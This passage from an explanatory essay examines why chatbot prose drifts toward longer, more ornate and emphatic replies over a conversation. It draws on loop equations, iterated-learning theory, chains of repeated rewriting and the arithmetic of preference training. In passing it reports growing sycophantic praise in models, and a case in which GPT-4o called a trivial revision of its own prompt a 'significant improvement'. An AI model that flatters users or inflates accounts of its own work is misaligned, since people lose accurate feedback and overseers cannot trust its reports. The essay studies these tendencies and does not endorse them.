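The middle column probably overstates the influence of conversation history. Simhi and colleagues arranged the questions so that each one resembled the last, and a model that refuses one dangerous request is likely to refuse a similar one whatever came before. They therefore ran a check on Llama 3.1, keeping the question fixed and varying what preceded it. The last column adds up the probabilities they report for that check. The two columns aren't strictly comparable, because the check used a single model and questions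 chosen because its answers varied. Still, most of the persistence in refusals seems to come from the similarity of the questions. Similarity accounts for less of the persistence in sycophancy, which matters more for drift because praise is one of the things users complain about.

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which they tested only on false answers and sycophancy, gave sums between 0.99 and 1.40 without that check. The latest reply had the most influence, and the two before it contributed less. Most of the effect disappeared when the researchers shuffled the questions. They conclude that conversation history affects a model less when the topic keeps changing, though shuffling also removes the similarity between neighbouring questions.

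The "trap" they describe concerns activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. They averaged the activations separately for replies with and without a habit, and measured the angle between the two averages. The wider the angle, the more persistent the habit tended to be, with a correlation of 0.78 over 18 combinations of model and question set. When a model switched from one behaviour to the other, its activations typically moved only about three quarters of the way across. This is consistent with a trace of the old behaviour remaining, but the correlation doesn't establish that the arrangement of the activations causes the habit to persist.

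### How far models copy style

The most direct evidence on style comes from experiments that ask a model to imitate a particular writer. In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) gave models five writing samples by one of 400 ordinary authors and a summary of another text by the same author, then asked them to write that text in the author's style. They also trained software to identify a text's author and counted how often the right author was among its top five guesses.

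GPT-4o's emails scored 29% when the model had only the summary and 60% when it also had the samples. Its blog posts rose from 17% to 39%. The authors' real emails scored 80% and their real blog posts 96%. So models pick up some style from examples, but only part of it. The software's score also depends on subject matter, which the samples may have helped the model get right.

Increasing the number of samples from two to ten made little difference to the scores, and the output often fell back to a generic tone. In the experiments on exact repeats, by contrast, the probability of the repeated text keeps rising until the text is nearly certain.

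Other work on imitation is mixed. *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (2025) presents a method for identifying authors that assumes a model can pick up a style from a single example. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (2026) found that GPT-4o's imitations didn't fool software that checks authorship. According to *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026), more elaborate attacks have succeeded up to 78% of the time.

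Copying should be easier for a chat model than for the models in these tests, because the examples in its context are mostly its own replies, so it doesn't have to shift from its usual tone to someone else's. None of these studies tested that case by planting florid replies in a conversation and counting the adjectives and metaphors in the next reply.

The evidence on length comes closer to a direct test. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* replaced each earlier reply in real conversations with a one-sentence summary. The median length of the next reply fell by about 25% across four models, including GPT-5.2. The paper explains that models tend to repeat what they have already covered when the full replies are in their context. It also lists "stylistic artifacts" among what carries over from one reply to the next.

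This is fairly good evidence that long earlier replies make later ones longer. But the earlier replies came from recorded chats, so the models were mostly reading text that another model had written. The summaries were also very short, and some of the reduction may come from models copying their brevity. In that case, the form of the earlier replies would still affect the length of the next one.

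### Why copying alone doesn't make prose more ornate

Copying can explain why a mannerism recurs and becomes more frequent. Greater frequency alone raises some counts of emphasis. If "absolutely" appears in one paragraph of the first reply and in every paragraph of the tenth, the number of intensifiers per 100 words has risen, even if no sentence is more emphatic than the first one that used the word.

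But copying doesn't favour any particular style. "Perhaps" should spread as easily as "absolutely", and a model that begins with clipped technical notes should go on writing them. Nam and colleagues observed replies becoming more alike, which would also fit the shrinking vocabulary that researchers report in debates between models. Neither result shows replies becoming more ornate. If ornate phrases spread more often than plain ones, something other than copying must first be adding more of them to the conversation.

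Copying also doesn't explain why the praise grew stronger in the invented exchange about the garden shed, unless a model can copy a trend as well as a phrase. After three openings, each more enthusiastic than the last, an even more enthusiastic fourth is a natural continuation, just as 8 is after 2, 4 and 6. None of the experiments described here tested this, and something else would still have to cause the first few increases in enthusiasm.

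## How a small bias grows or levels off

A bias too slight to notice in one reply can become obvious by the fiftieth, because each reply becomes part of the input for the next. The blogger Scott Alexander has suggested that this amplification explains how copies of Claude behave when they talk to each other. Whether the bias levels off depends mainly on how much of one reply's style carries over to the next.

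### The loop as one equation

Let $x_t$ be the intensity of some trait in a model's reply number $t$, for example a score for emphasis on which 0 is completely plain. Suppose that each reply adds a small bias $b$ and keeps a share $g$ of the previous reply's intensity. Then

$$x_{t+1} = b + g\,x_t$$

With $b = 0.05$ and a plain start ($x_0 = 0$), the first reply scores 0.05 whatever the value of $g$, but later scores vary a lot with $g$.

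| Share carried over ($g$) | Reply 1 | Reply 10 | Reply 20 | Reply 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| 1.05 | 0.05 | 0.63 | 1.7 | 10.5 |

If $g$ is below 1, the intensity approaches a resting point $x^*$, where each reply is as intense as the one before. At that point $x^* = b + g\,x^*$, so

$$x^* = \frac{b}{1-g}$$

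This gives 0.10 for $g = 0.5$ and 0.50 for $g = 0.9$. Since the first reply scores $b$, the conversation ends up $1/(1-g)$ times as emphatic as it began, which is 2 times for $g = 0.5$, 10 times for $g = 0.9$ and 100 times for $g = 0.99$. With $g = 1$, every reply adds another 0.05 and the score never levels off. With $g$ above 1, each increase is larger than the last.

After ten replies, the three larger values of $g$ have produced scores of 0.33, 0.50 and 0.63, which would be hard to tell apart given how much replies vary by chance. A ten-reply experiment could therefore show that emphasis is rising without showing whether it will stop rising.

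Levelling off doesn't prove that $g$ is below 1 either. A runaway process would also level off eventually, because only so many words can be intensifiers.

The equation also includes only the latest reply, although the model has the whole transcript in its context. If each reply carried over the average of all the earlier ones, even $g = 1$ would give only 0.27 by reply 50. Simhi and colleagues found that the latest reply influenced the next one most and the two before it had less influence, so actual drift is probably between the two versions. Nobody appears to have estimated $b$ or $g$ for ornate prose.

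If a user's pushback lowers the intensity of each reply by a fixed amount $c$, the resting point falls to $(b-c)/(1-g)$. With $g = 0.9$ and $c = 0.02$, that is 0.30 instead of 0.50. A single complaint has a less lasting effect, because even if it lowers the intensity to 0, the intensity is back at 0.33 ten replies later.

Users may also object more strongly when the prose is worse. Suppose each comment removes a tenth of the previous reply's intensity. This reduces $g$ by 0.1, so the resting point for $g = 0.9$ falls to 0.25, and the runaway case with $g = 1.05$ now settles at 1.0. The fixed correction of 0.02 only slows the runaway case, and the score still reaches 6.3 by reply 50 and keeps rising.

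### Regression to the mean

Regression to the mean, in its strict sense, predicts that unusually exaggerated machine prose will tend to be followed by less exaggerated prose, though people sometimes use the term to explain the exaggeration. It is the tendency of an extreme value to be followed by one nearer the average. For example, very tall parents typically have children who are taller than average but shorter than they are. This happens whenever two values are related but not perfectly so, because an extreme value is usually due partly to chance, and the same chance effects are unlikely to recur.

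With $g$ between 0 and 1, the loop behaves in the same way. Subtracting the resting point from both sides gives

$$x_{t+1} - x^* = g\,(x_t - x^*)$$

With $g = 0.9$, a reply far more florid than usual is followed, on average, by one nine tenths as far from the resting point. So a user who complains about the most florid reply in a conversation will probably get a plainer one next, even if the complaint has no effect.

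Regression toward the model's average produces exaggeration only if that average is more emphatic than the starting text. Suppose emphasis is scored from 0 to 1 and the model's average is 0.5. A user's plain draft at 0.1 would become more emphatic as the model revised it, and an advertisement at 0.9 would become less so. Regression doesn't explain why the average is as high as 0.5, which is most likely a result of training.

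A typical first reply already reflects the model's baseline style, so regression to that baseline should leave later replies about the same. Regression matters when something has moved the conversation away from the baseline, such as a pasted draft, an instruction about tone or an unusually plain first reply. It can't make replies more ornate than the baseline. In the equation, the rise from 0.05 to 0.50 needs carry-over as well as bias.

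Wikipedia's *Signs of AI writing*, a guide to recognising machine-written text, uses the term to explain why such text becomes "simultaneously less specific and more exaggerated". Models tend to replace unusual facts, which are statistically rare, with common, positive descriptions. For example, the "inventor of the first train-coupling device" might become "a revolutionary titan of industry".

Regression explains the loss of detail well. Few people have invented a train coupling, so a model that leans towards common descriptions will tend to omit it. But regression doesn't explain the exaggeration, because "an engineer" would be just as generic as "titan of industry". The guide explains the exaggeration with a second premise, that text on the internet generally describes famous people in positive, important-sounding language. The account is consistent with that premise included, but regression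 contributes nothing to this part of the explanation.

The premise is also about famous people and doesn't obviously apply to a paragraph about a garden shed. Post-training has moved a chat model's average away from the internet's average. The guide uses the inventor as an illustration and contains no measurements. It describes models' baseline style, not how their style changes over a conversation.

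### Starting from a very florid text

Regression and runaway amplification both predict that plain text will become more emphatic if the model's average is emphatic enough, but they make different predictions about text that is already very florid.

If a conversation starts at an intensity of 3 and $g = 0.9$, the score falls to about 1.4 after ten replies and 0.51 after fifty, almost the same as if the conversation had started plain. With $g = 1.05$, the score rises to 5.5 after ten replies and about 45 after fifty, unless it first reaches a limit on how intense the language can get. If the model only copies, so that $b = 0$ and $g = 1$, the score stays at 3.

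Developers can plant replies in a conversation, so this experiment would be fairly easy to run. One group of conversations would begin with planted plain replies and another with florid ones, with the same user messages in both. If the two groups converge, there is a resting point. If both go up, there isn't one below the ceiling. The experiment would need to run for much longer than ten replies, because with $g = 0.9$ the two groups would still be about 1.0 apart after ten.

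Whether the drift grows or levels off could also depend on how florid the first reply is. If carry-over is weak for mild prose and strong for extravagant prose, later replies would become plainer after a slightly florid start but more florid after a very florid one. Testing only two starting points wouldn't be enough to detect such a threshold. The closest existing evidence comes from experiments in which a model repeatedly rewrites a text, although the model in those experiments usually sees only the latest version.

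### What happens in chains of learners

Researchers who study the evolution of language worked out much of the theory before chatbots existed. In "iterated learning", one person learns a language from another's speech and then speaks to the next learner, who learns from that. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, asked where such a chain ends up if every learner reasons by Bayes' rule:

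$$P(h \mid d) \propto P(d \mid h)\,P(h)$$

Here $h$ is a possible language and $d$ is the speech the learner hears. The prior, $P(h)$, is how probable the learner considers each language before hearing anything. For Griffiths and Kalish, the prior covers everything that makes some languages easier to adopt than others, including memory limits and past experience as well as innate biases. The closest equivalent in a chat model would be the tendencies it acquired in training.

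The outcome depends on how learners choose a language after calculating the probabilities. They can sample, so that if a language has a probability of 60%, they choose it 60% of the time, or they can always choose the most probable language.

Griffiths and Kalish give a small example with two languages. Each has one word, "Gavagai", which speakers say for some objects and not for others. The word is used the same way in both languages for half of the objects. Each learner sees one object and hears whether the previous speaker says the word for it. Speakers get this wrong 5% of the time. The prior probability is 60% for the first language and 40% for the second.

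If the learners sample, their formulas give the following rule for the probability $P_n$ that the $n$-th learner speaks the first language:

$$P_{n+1} \approx 0.36 + 0.40\,P_n$$

This is the same equation as before, with $b = 0.36$ and $g = 0.40$, and its resting point is $0.36/0.60 = 0.6$, which is the prior. A chain that starts with a speaker of the second language rises from 0% to 36%, 50%, 56% and 58%. One that starts with a speaker of the first falls from 100% to 76%, 66% and 63%. Griffiths and Kalish prove that chains of samplers return to the prior in general, as long as a chain can get from any language to any other. The effect of the first learner's data fades, while the prior affects every learner.

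If the learners choose the most probable language instead, the first language's share settles at about 95%. Half of the time, the languages agree on the object, so the learner learns nothing about which language is being used and falls back on the prior. A learner who samples then chooses the first language 60% of the time, but one who takes the most probable language always chooses it. Any prior between 50% and 95% in favour of the first language leads to the same share.

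Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths (2007), in *Innateness and culture in the evolution of language*, argue from this kind of result that cultural transmission can magnify weak biases. An earlier paper with the same title, by Dowman, Kirby and Griffiths, gives a larger example, in which a language assigns each of four meanings to one of four classes, making 256 possible languages. The learners slightly prefer regular languages, which put all the meanings in one class. Each of the four fully regular languages has a prior probability of 0.58%, compared with 0.34% for a fully irregular one.

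Together, the regular languages start with about 2.3% of the probability. When learners always chose the likeliest language, that share rose to 58% if each learner heard ten examples, 70% with six and 84% with three, so the shared preference had more effect when learners heard less. *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure*, which reviews this work, concludes that learners need some bias for the effect to occur, but that the strength of that bias makes no difference in this model.

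Some experimental evidence supports the version with sampling. In a study reported in *Iterated Learning* (2007), people learned functions from examples that earlier participants had produced, and the chains converged on the learners' own biases, as the theory predicts.

### When small preferences compound

Many chat systems use a setting called temperature to sharpen a model's token probabilities before drawing a token at random. At a temperature of 0.5, the software squares the odds between any two tokens. This puts the model somewhere between sampling from the original probabilities and always choosing the most likely token.

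Suppose that a model choosing between an ornate phrase and a plain one has a 60% chance of picking the ornate one, or odds of 1.5 to 1. Squaring the odds gives 2.25 to 1, or 69%. If the model then adopts that new rate from the transcript and the software squares the odds again, the rate rises to 84%, and a third round raises it to 96%.

This growth depends on the carry-over between rounds. If the model went back to 60% before every reply, the rate would stay at 69% however long the conversation went on. Squaring also strengthens whichever option is ahead, so a model that started at 40% ornate would fall to 31%, 16% and then 4%. The logarithm of the odds doubles each round, which is the loop equation with $b = 0$ and $g = 2$. The rate moves further from 50% whichever side it starts on, so a model with terse habits would become terser.

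Without sharpening, self-reinforcement needn't produce any drift on average. Imagine an urn with three red balls, standing for ornate phrases, and two white ones, standing for plain phrases. Someone draws a ball and puts it back with another of the same colour. After a red draw, the chance of red rises from 60% to 67%, and after a white draw it falls to 50%. The average chance of red on the second draw is $0.6 \times 67\% + 0.4 \times 50\% = 60\%$, and it stays at 60% for every later draw. Even so, some urns end up almost all red and others almost all white.

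A model that treated its transcript like this would become more ornate in some conversations and plainer in others. Its replies would become more ornate on average only if there were another cause, such as sharpening or a preference for emphasis that adds to the drift with each new reply.

Each learner in a chain hears only the previous speaker, while a model in a chat rereads the full transcript. By the same reasoning as for the 256 languages, this extra evidence should limit how much the model's prior preferences can dominate. When software replaces an old conversation with a short summary, it removes most of that evidence, and the model may return to its defaults sooner. This is a guess based on the theory, and the summary could instead preserve the style.

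The user writes half of the messages and has preferences too. *Interindividual Variation Refuses to Go Away* describes research on chains of learners with different biases. In that account, the stronger biases tend to prevail, though indirectly. A user with a mild preference for plain prose might do little to restrain a model with a strong bias toward emphasis.

### Bounded drift in an experiment

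Dongre and colleagues tested whether models move further and further from a goal as a conversation goes on. They compared each model with a reference, GPT-4.1, which received the same goal and read the same conversation. At each turn they measured how much the two models' probabilities for the next tokens differed, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D_t = \sum_y q_t(y)\,\log\frac{q_t(y)}{p_t(y)}$$

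Here $q_t$ is the tested model's distribution and $p_t$ is the reference's. The divergence is 0 if they are identical. Suppose the reference gives an ornate word and a plain word a probability of 50% each. The divergence is 0.37 whether the tested model gives 90% to the ornate word or to the plain one, so a rise in divergence can't show whether the prose has become more ornate or less.

They describe the change from turn to turn with an equation similar to the one for the loop:

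$$D_{t+1} = D_t + h(D_t) + \eta_t - \delta_t$$

The function $h$ stands for systematic change, $\eta_t$ for random variation and $\delta_t$ for the effect of a reminder. If $h$ is negative when the divergence is high, the divergence tends to fall back towards a stable level.

In the first task, the bullet-point task described earlier, models rewrote a passage over eight turns while the user kept asking for a less formal style. In the second, from a test called τ-bench, models played customers with a fixed goal, such as booking a flight under certain conditions. The models were Qwen 2 7B and the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1.

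The divergence did not keep growing in either task. In the customer task it stayed within a fairly narrow band, averaging between 5.8 and 6.9 depending on the model. Dongre and colleagues conclude that drift settles at an equilibrium and that the common view of steady decay is wrong.

They support this by fitting a straight line to the changes, $D_{t+1} - D_t = a + kD_t$. The slope $k$ was always negative, which they interpret as a restoring force. Without reminders, it was −0.96 for GPT-4.1, −1.05 for the larger Llama and −1.43 for the smaller one. The loop's carry-over is $g = 1 + k$, so these slopes correspond to carry-overs of 0.04, −0.05 and −0.43.

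A carry-over near zero means that one turn's divergence barely predicts the next turn's. If each turn were an independent draw around a fixed average, a lower value would usually follow a high one because of regression to the mean, and the slope would be close to −1 even if nothing pulled divergence back toward the average. The results are still evidence against divergence building up over these turns, but they don't show that anything corrects it.

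Reminders had a modest effect. In the customer task, restating the goal at turns 4 and 7 reduced the average divergence by 6 to 12%. A judge model, OpenAI's o1, rated how well the replies matched the customer's goal and profile on a scale of 1 to 5. The average scores rose by 16 to 27%, for example from 2.69 to 3.42 for the larger Llama. The reminders came at fixed turns and were compared with runs without them, so a recovery that would have happened anyway doesn't explain the improvement. In some cases the divergence started to rise again after the reminders.

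The estimated resting levels are less consistent. With reminders, the level fell from 20.4 to 17.6 for the smaller Llama but rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for the larger one, although the paper describes the shift as consistently downward. The paper also puts GPT-4.1's divergence from itself below 0.05 in one passage but estimates its resting level at 1.8 in another. Eight turns are very few for estimating a resting level.

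One example in the paper does concern length. The task was to rewrite a passage on photosynthesis within 130 words. The smaller Llama's versions had 118, 170 and 160 words, then 125 after a reminder, while GPT-4.1's stayed between 110 and 120. The bullet points printed beside these counts have far fewer words than listed, so the example is probably abridged or only illustrative.

The reference model is a bigger problem for measuring stylistic drift. GPT-4.1 reads the same conversation as the model under test, so if the conversation made both more florid in the same way, the divergence would stay flat. Dongre and colleagues acknowledge that a different reference could give different estimates. Both tasks also hold the model to a fixed goal, and in the customer task it plays the customer, not the assistant. They didn't test open-ended chat or fiction, where ornate prose has more room to develop,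 or conversations of fifty turns, where a slow rise would be easier to tell from a runaway one.

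## What happens when a model rewrites its own text many times

In some experiments, a model rewrites a text repeatedly with no user involved. Software gives the model the text with an instruction such as "rephrase this", then returns each answer to the model with the same instruction. The model usually sees only the latest version. These chains tend to make texts more alike, and some make them longer while others make them shorter. Nobody seems to have counted adjectives or metaphors from step to step, so the evidence on ornament comes mostly from the few chains whose text researchers have published.

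### What a single rewrite does

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* compared one round of machine editing with human revision. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, 86 university students drafted essays about self-driving cars, got comments from an expert and revised their drafts. The researchers later gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku.

Even when told to make only minimal edits, the models used 40 to 87% more adjectives and 31 to 56% fewer pronouns than the drafts. The students' own revisions typically changed each of these by less than 5%. The models also used more emotional words, both positive and negative. All three models moved the essays in a similar direction, towards a kind of text that none of the students had written.

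Rewrites that added adjectives weren't always longer. In one example, GPT-5 mini cut a student's 140-word opening to 90 words, dropping most of the arguments against self-driving cars, but added four adjectives the student hadn't used: "fatal", "careful", "rigorous" and "responsible".

In a separate experiment, people who let a model write much of their essay rated the result as less creative and less in their own voice than people who wrote unaided rated theirs, but the two groups were about equally satisfied. Users may therefore tolerate this kind of prose in a chat, and if they don't object, they do nothing to slow the loop.

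An increase of this size can't repeat on every pass. If each pass raised the share of adjectives by 40%, ten passes would multiply it by 29, which would put it above 100% in any ordinary text.

### One sentence, fifty rewrites

Tacheny (2025), in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, asked a small version of DeepSeek-R1, with 8 billion parameters, to make a sentence "slightly more natural and fluent" without changing its meaning. The original sentence was "Music has the power to connect people across cultures and generations." The model then rewrote each new version in the same way, for 50 rewrites in total.

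Tacheny used software to score how similar two versions were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. Each version scored between 0.82 and 0.95 against the one before, and similarity to the original sentence levelled off at about 0.75. In a second chain, Tacheny instructed the model to summarise the text and then negate its main idea. Consecutive versions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.6, and the chain never settled.

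Tacheny concludes that the prompt determines whether a chain converges or wanders. That is probably right, but an instruction to reverse the meaning every time nearly rules out convergence. The paper also reports only one run of each chain, from one starting sentence.

Tacheny didn't measure length or ornament, but the paper includes every version of the music sentence except the fifteenth, so readers can measure both.

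| Versions | Average words |
|---|---|
| Original | 11 |
| 1–10 | 16 |
| 11–20 | 18 |
| 21–30 | 23 |
| 31–40 | 21 |
| 41–50 | 27 |

The sentence more than doubled in length, and the last ten versions were the longest group. By then its meaning had stabilised, according to the paper's measure, but its length may not have.

Ornament, by contrast, appeared in the first rewrite and did not clearly increase after that. The original sentence has no adjectives. In the first rewrite, three of the 15 words (20%) are adjectives, including "remarkable". In versions 24 and 50 the share is 19%, counting words like "unifying" and "shared" as adjectives. The emphatic words changed without clearly getting stronger. Early versions call music's power "remarkable" or "extraordinary", and later ones mostly use "powerful", "potent" and "profound". Version 14 is almost plain again, but version 16 calls music "a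 powerful force".

In this chain, the first rewrite did most of the embellishing, and later ones mainly added length. The amount of ornament seems to be near a stable level rather than growing without limit. The instruction may partly explain the growth in length, because a model that has to improve a sentence 50 times may eventually find nothing to do but add to it.

### Settling down and swapping words

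*Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026) tested repeated refinement on scientific abstracts instead of a single sentence. Most edits came in the first few rounds. After that, the changes shrank roughly exponentially to a low level, though not to zero. The loop equation produces the same kind of curve when the carry-over is below 1. The paper suggests that repeated revision moves a text towards a style the model tends to produce, and that further rounds may mostly add "stylistic churn".

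A paraphrase has to differ from the text it paraphrases, so a chain of paraphrases can't stop changing. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had eight models paraphrase 1,000 English sentences 15 times in a row. The chains soon began to alternate between two forms. One original sentence described the filibuster, a delaying tactic in the US Senate, as a "balance". In the seventh version it is "a safeguard", in the eighth "a protection", and in the ninth "a safeguard" again.

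To measure this, Wang and colleagues calculated how much editing it would take to turn each version into the one from two rounds earlier, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. They subtracted the chain's average distance from 1, so a higher score means a closer match. Llama 3 70B scored 0.60, GPT-4o 0.81 and Qwen2.5-7B 0.86. A chain that had stopped changing would also score 1, so a high score doesn't prove that the versions alternate. Comparing every version with every other gives better evidence, because the odd-numbered versions resemble each other and so do the even-numbered ones.

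According to Wang and colleagues, the cycle occurs because paraphrasing works in both directions. If B is a good paraphrase of A, then A is a good paraphrase of B, and the model has already assigned A a high probability. The cycle persisted when they switched between differently worded prompts or between four models. It also appeared when the task was to polish a text or make it clearer, which is closer to what people ask of a chatbot.

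The way the software chose each version probably strengthened the cycle. In each round, it generated ten candidates and passed on the most probable one, much like the learners in the previous section who always chose the likeliest language. Choosing a candidate at random weakened the cycle.

The study does not measure length or ornament. The filibuster sentence grew from 16 words to 21 but became less vivid. Senators who were "steamrolling the opposition" in the original were "dominating the minority" in the ninth version.

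Some chains of rewrites keep changing their vocabulary without getting longer. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), GPT-4o repeatedly revised its own prompt, the instructions for how it should behave. The prompt stayed between 200 and 300 words long over 101 revisions, although about 30% of its distinct words were new each time. In one example that the paper analyses, most of the changes swapped one adjective or section label for another within the same structure, yet GPT-4o described the result as a "significant improvement". The paper doesn't report whether adjectives made up a growing share of the prompt.

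### Looser instructions, stronger pull

The largest of these experiments, reported in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024), had 1,800 chains of 50 steps each. It used six models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and two versions of Llama 3, and 20 human texts that ranged from scientific abstracts to hostile social media comments. The model had to rephrase the text in some chains, take inspiration from it in others, and continue it in the rest.

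Software scored every text for four things: toxicity (rude or hostile language), positivity, difficulty and length in characters. The difficulty score depends on the length of sentences and the share of long words. To find where a property was heading, Perez and colleagues fitted a straight line to the chains:

$$\text{final} = I + s \times \text{initial}$$

The line implies a resting point at $I/(1-s)$. They call this the position of an attractor and define the attractor's strength as $1-s$. For example, if $I$ is 400 characters and $s$ is 0.2, the resting point is 500 characters. A text of 1,000 characters would end at 600, and one of 200 would end at 440.

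The strength of 0.8 in this example covers all 50 steps together. In the loop equation, a carry-over of about 0.97 per step would produce it, so a text could change little at each step and still move a long way over the chain.

Toxicity quickly fell to almost zero. Positivity hardly changed when the task was to rephrase, but settled at a higher level when the task was looser. Texts tended to shrink with GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B and to grow with GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral.

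These statements about length come from the distributions that Perez and colleagues plotted. Their formal test found no reliable difference between models in the length at which texts settle, but it probably couldn't have detected one, because its uncertainty intervals are about as wide as its starting assumptions would produce without any data.

The pull was weakest for rephrasing, stronger for taking inspiration and strongest for continuing. Continuing scored 0.22 to 0.42 higher than rephrasing on the scale from 0 to 1. In a further test, Llama 3 8B received instructions ranging from "very minor" changes to "radical" ones. More freedom again meant a stronger pull, except on length.

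In one set of printed examples, the final tone depends heavily on the task. The chains start with an angry comment of about 150 words, in which a Vietnam veteran tells someone they are no friend of his and calls them an "ignorant, arrogant, hypocritical blow-hard". After 50 rephrasings by GPT-3.5, the comment becomes a stiff 48-word note about ending a friendship. After 50 rounds of taking inspiration, it becomes an essay on "authentic connections" that describes every interaction as "infused with love and gratitude". The chain of continuations ends with a tribute to someone who has died, calling their laughter "a beacon of hope in our darkest days".

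The last two texts are more florid than a plain description of the quarrel would be, but neither is longer than the original comment, and each is a single example from an old model. Still, they suggest that a model's default tone shows most when the input puts few limits on what the output must contain, as is often the case in casual chat and fiction.

Perez and colleagues also compared two models before and after instruction tuning. The tuned versions settled on shorter and more difficult texts. This is some evidence that such training doesn't always make a model wordier, though readers could still find longer words or sentences ornate.

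Mistral 7B did show runaway growth, at least for a time. When it had to keep continuing a text, it sometimes began to add hashtags. In one chain the number jumped from 12 to 283 in a single step, and by step 45 the text consisted of hashtags and brief descriptions. Perez and colleagues removed the hashtags before their main analysis. A smooth equation with a fixed carry-over wouldn't have predicted such a sudden jump. In other places the length dropped back to its earlier level after the jump.

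### Plain and emphatic starting texts

If repeated rewriting moves text toward a particular level of ornateness, plain texts should become more ornate and very ornate texts plainer. None of these experiments used starting texts selected for how ornate they were, but some compared different kinds of text after a single rewrite.

*Voice Under Revision* (2026) studied how models from three companies rewrote personal stories. Transcripts of spoken history changed the most, followed by informal Reddit posts, then written recollections, which were already fairly formal. Contractions such as "don't" became rarer in the transcripts but slightly more common in the recollections. These opposite shifts are better evidence that the models move text toward a common style than a general drop in contractions would be. Telling the models to preserve the writer's voice reduced the changes by about a third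 but did not reverse them.

Length may work in a similar way. *CLEAR* (2025) found that models shortened arguments by 5 to 37% on average when rewriting them, except in a collection of very short texts, which grew by 40%. A tendency toward a medium length would explain both results, though very short texts are also hard to shorten.

The printed chains are also consistent with this. The music sentence started plain and became grander, while the veteran's insults and the "steamrolling" senators became milder when the task was to rephrase. If models amplified whatever emphasis they found, the insults should have become harsher. But developers train models to avoid abuse, so extravagant praise might not soften the way the insults did.

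### Copying a picture

Chains of images can drift much further from their starting point. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor*, Scott Alexander describes someone giving ChatGPT a well-known photograph and asking for the same scene five seconds later, hundreds of times in a row. By the end, everyone in the picture had become a grotesque caricature of a Black person, and the rest of the scene had disappeared. Alexander says that repeatedly asking ChatGPT just to reproduce the picture ends the same way.

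He suggests that the model has a very slight bias towards showing diverse people, perhaps because developers had tried to correct an earlier tendency to show only white ones. Each copy adds a little, and the next copy keeps it. This theory is plausible, but the evidence is anecdotal. The essay doesn't report how many chains people ran or how many ended differently, and nobody in it measured the bias in a single image. A small, consistent error in how the model reproduces colour could also push every copy the same way, without any preference about people.

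The example is still useful because copying carries over more of the earlier text than any other task. A copy is supposed to keep everything, so it also keeps whatever earlier copies added. A chat reply has to answer a new message, so it should carry over fewer of the last reply's quirks.

### How a chain differs from a chat

In most of these chains, the model works only from the latest version of the text, but in a chat it also has its earlier replies in context. The plain early replies might restrain the style, but a mannerism that has appeared in ten replies gives the model ten examples to copy.

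In one test, Wang and colleagues gave the model a little memory by showing it the previous paraphrase as well as the current one, and the chains began to repeat every three steps instead of every two. Because the new version had to differ from both texts, the test shows what happens when a model has to avoid its earlier wording, which it doesn't have to do in a chat.

A chain also has no user to complain, change the subject or praise the last reply. The instruction is the same at every step, while few users ask for the same improvement 50 times. If the instruction asks for an improvement, the model has to change something even when the text needs no changes. In experiments where two models talk to each other, each model sees the earlier conversation and receives a new message each turn, but there is still no human user.

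Most of these chains also differ from chat in that the model has to preserve a meaning, and the length of the input limits the length of the output. A chat reply usually says something new and can be any length. Continuing a text is the task most like chat, and it also had the strongest pull. But each model in those chains received only the previous continuation, so the veteran's quarrel was missing from the input after the first step. In a chat, it would have stayed in the transcript.

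## Why trained models favour long, ornate and emphatic prose

A model that keeps rewriting a text moves it towards its own default style, which post-training strongly shapes. Developers collect judgements about which of two replies is better, and a slight bias towards ornate prose in those judgements can become much stronger in the finished model, even though developers don't ask for that style.

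### How a slight preference becomes a habit

This training on preference judgements is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In its last step, developers adjust the assistant, called the "policy" at this stage, so that the reward model scores its replies highly.

The usual link between scores and judgements is the Bradley–Terry formula. If two replies have scores $R_1$ and $R_2$, the probability that a judge prefers the first is

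$$P = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}}$$

If judges choose the longer of two replies 55.7% of the time, and the replies differ only in length, the reward model has to score the longer reply higher by $\ln(0.557/0.443) \approx 0.23$ to match those judgements.

The last step maximises the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

$$R(x,y) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{RL}} \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}\big)$$

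Here $x$ is the prompt and $y$ the reply. The starting model, $\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}$, has learned only from example replies (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT), and $\pi_{\mathrm{RL}}$ is the model in training. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The policy that maximises this expression is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y \mid x)\; e^{R(x,y)/\lambda}$$

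Training therefore multiplies the odds of a long reply by $e^{0.23/\lambda}$. This is the judges' odds of 1.26 to 1 raised to the power $1/\lambda$, or the 25th power when $\lambda = 0.04$.

| Penalty strength ($\lambda$) | Odds multiplied by | Long replies, if 50% at the start | Long replies, if 10% at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.26 | 55.7% | 12% |
| 0.12 | 6.7 | 87% | 43% |
| 0.04 | 306 | 99.7% | 97% |

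Judges who would pick the short reply 44% of the time thus produce a model that writes one 0.3% of the time. Real training stops before it reaches this optimum, and scores depend on much more than length. But the same arithmetic applies to any trait that judges slightly prefer, such as a warmer opening or a grander adjective.

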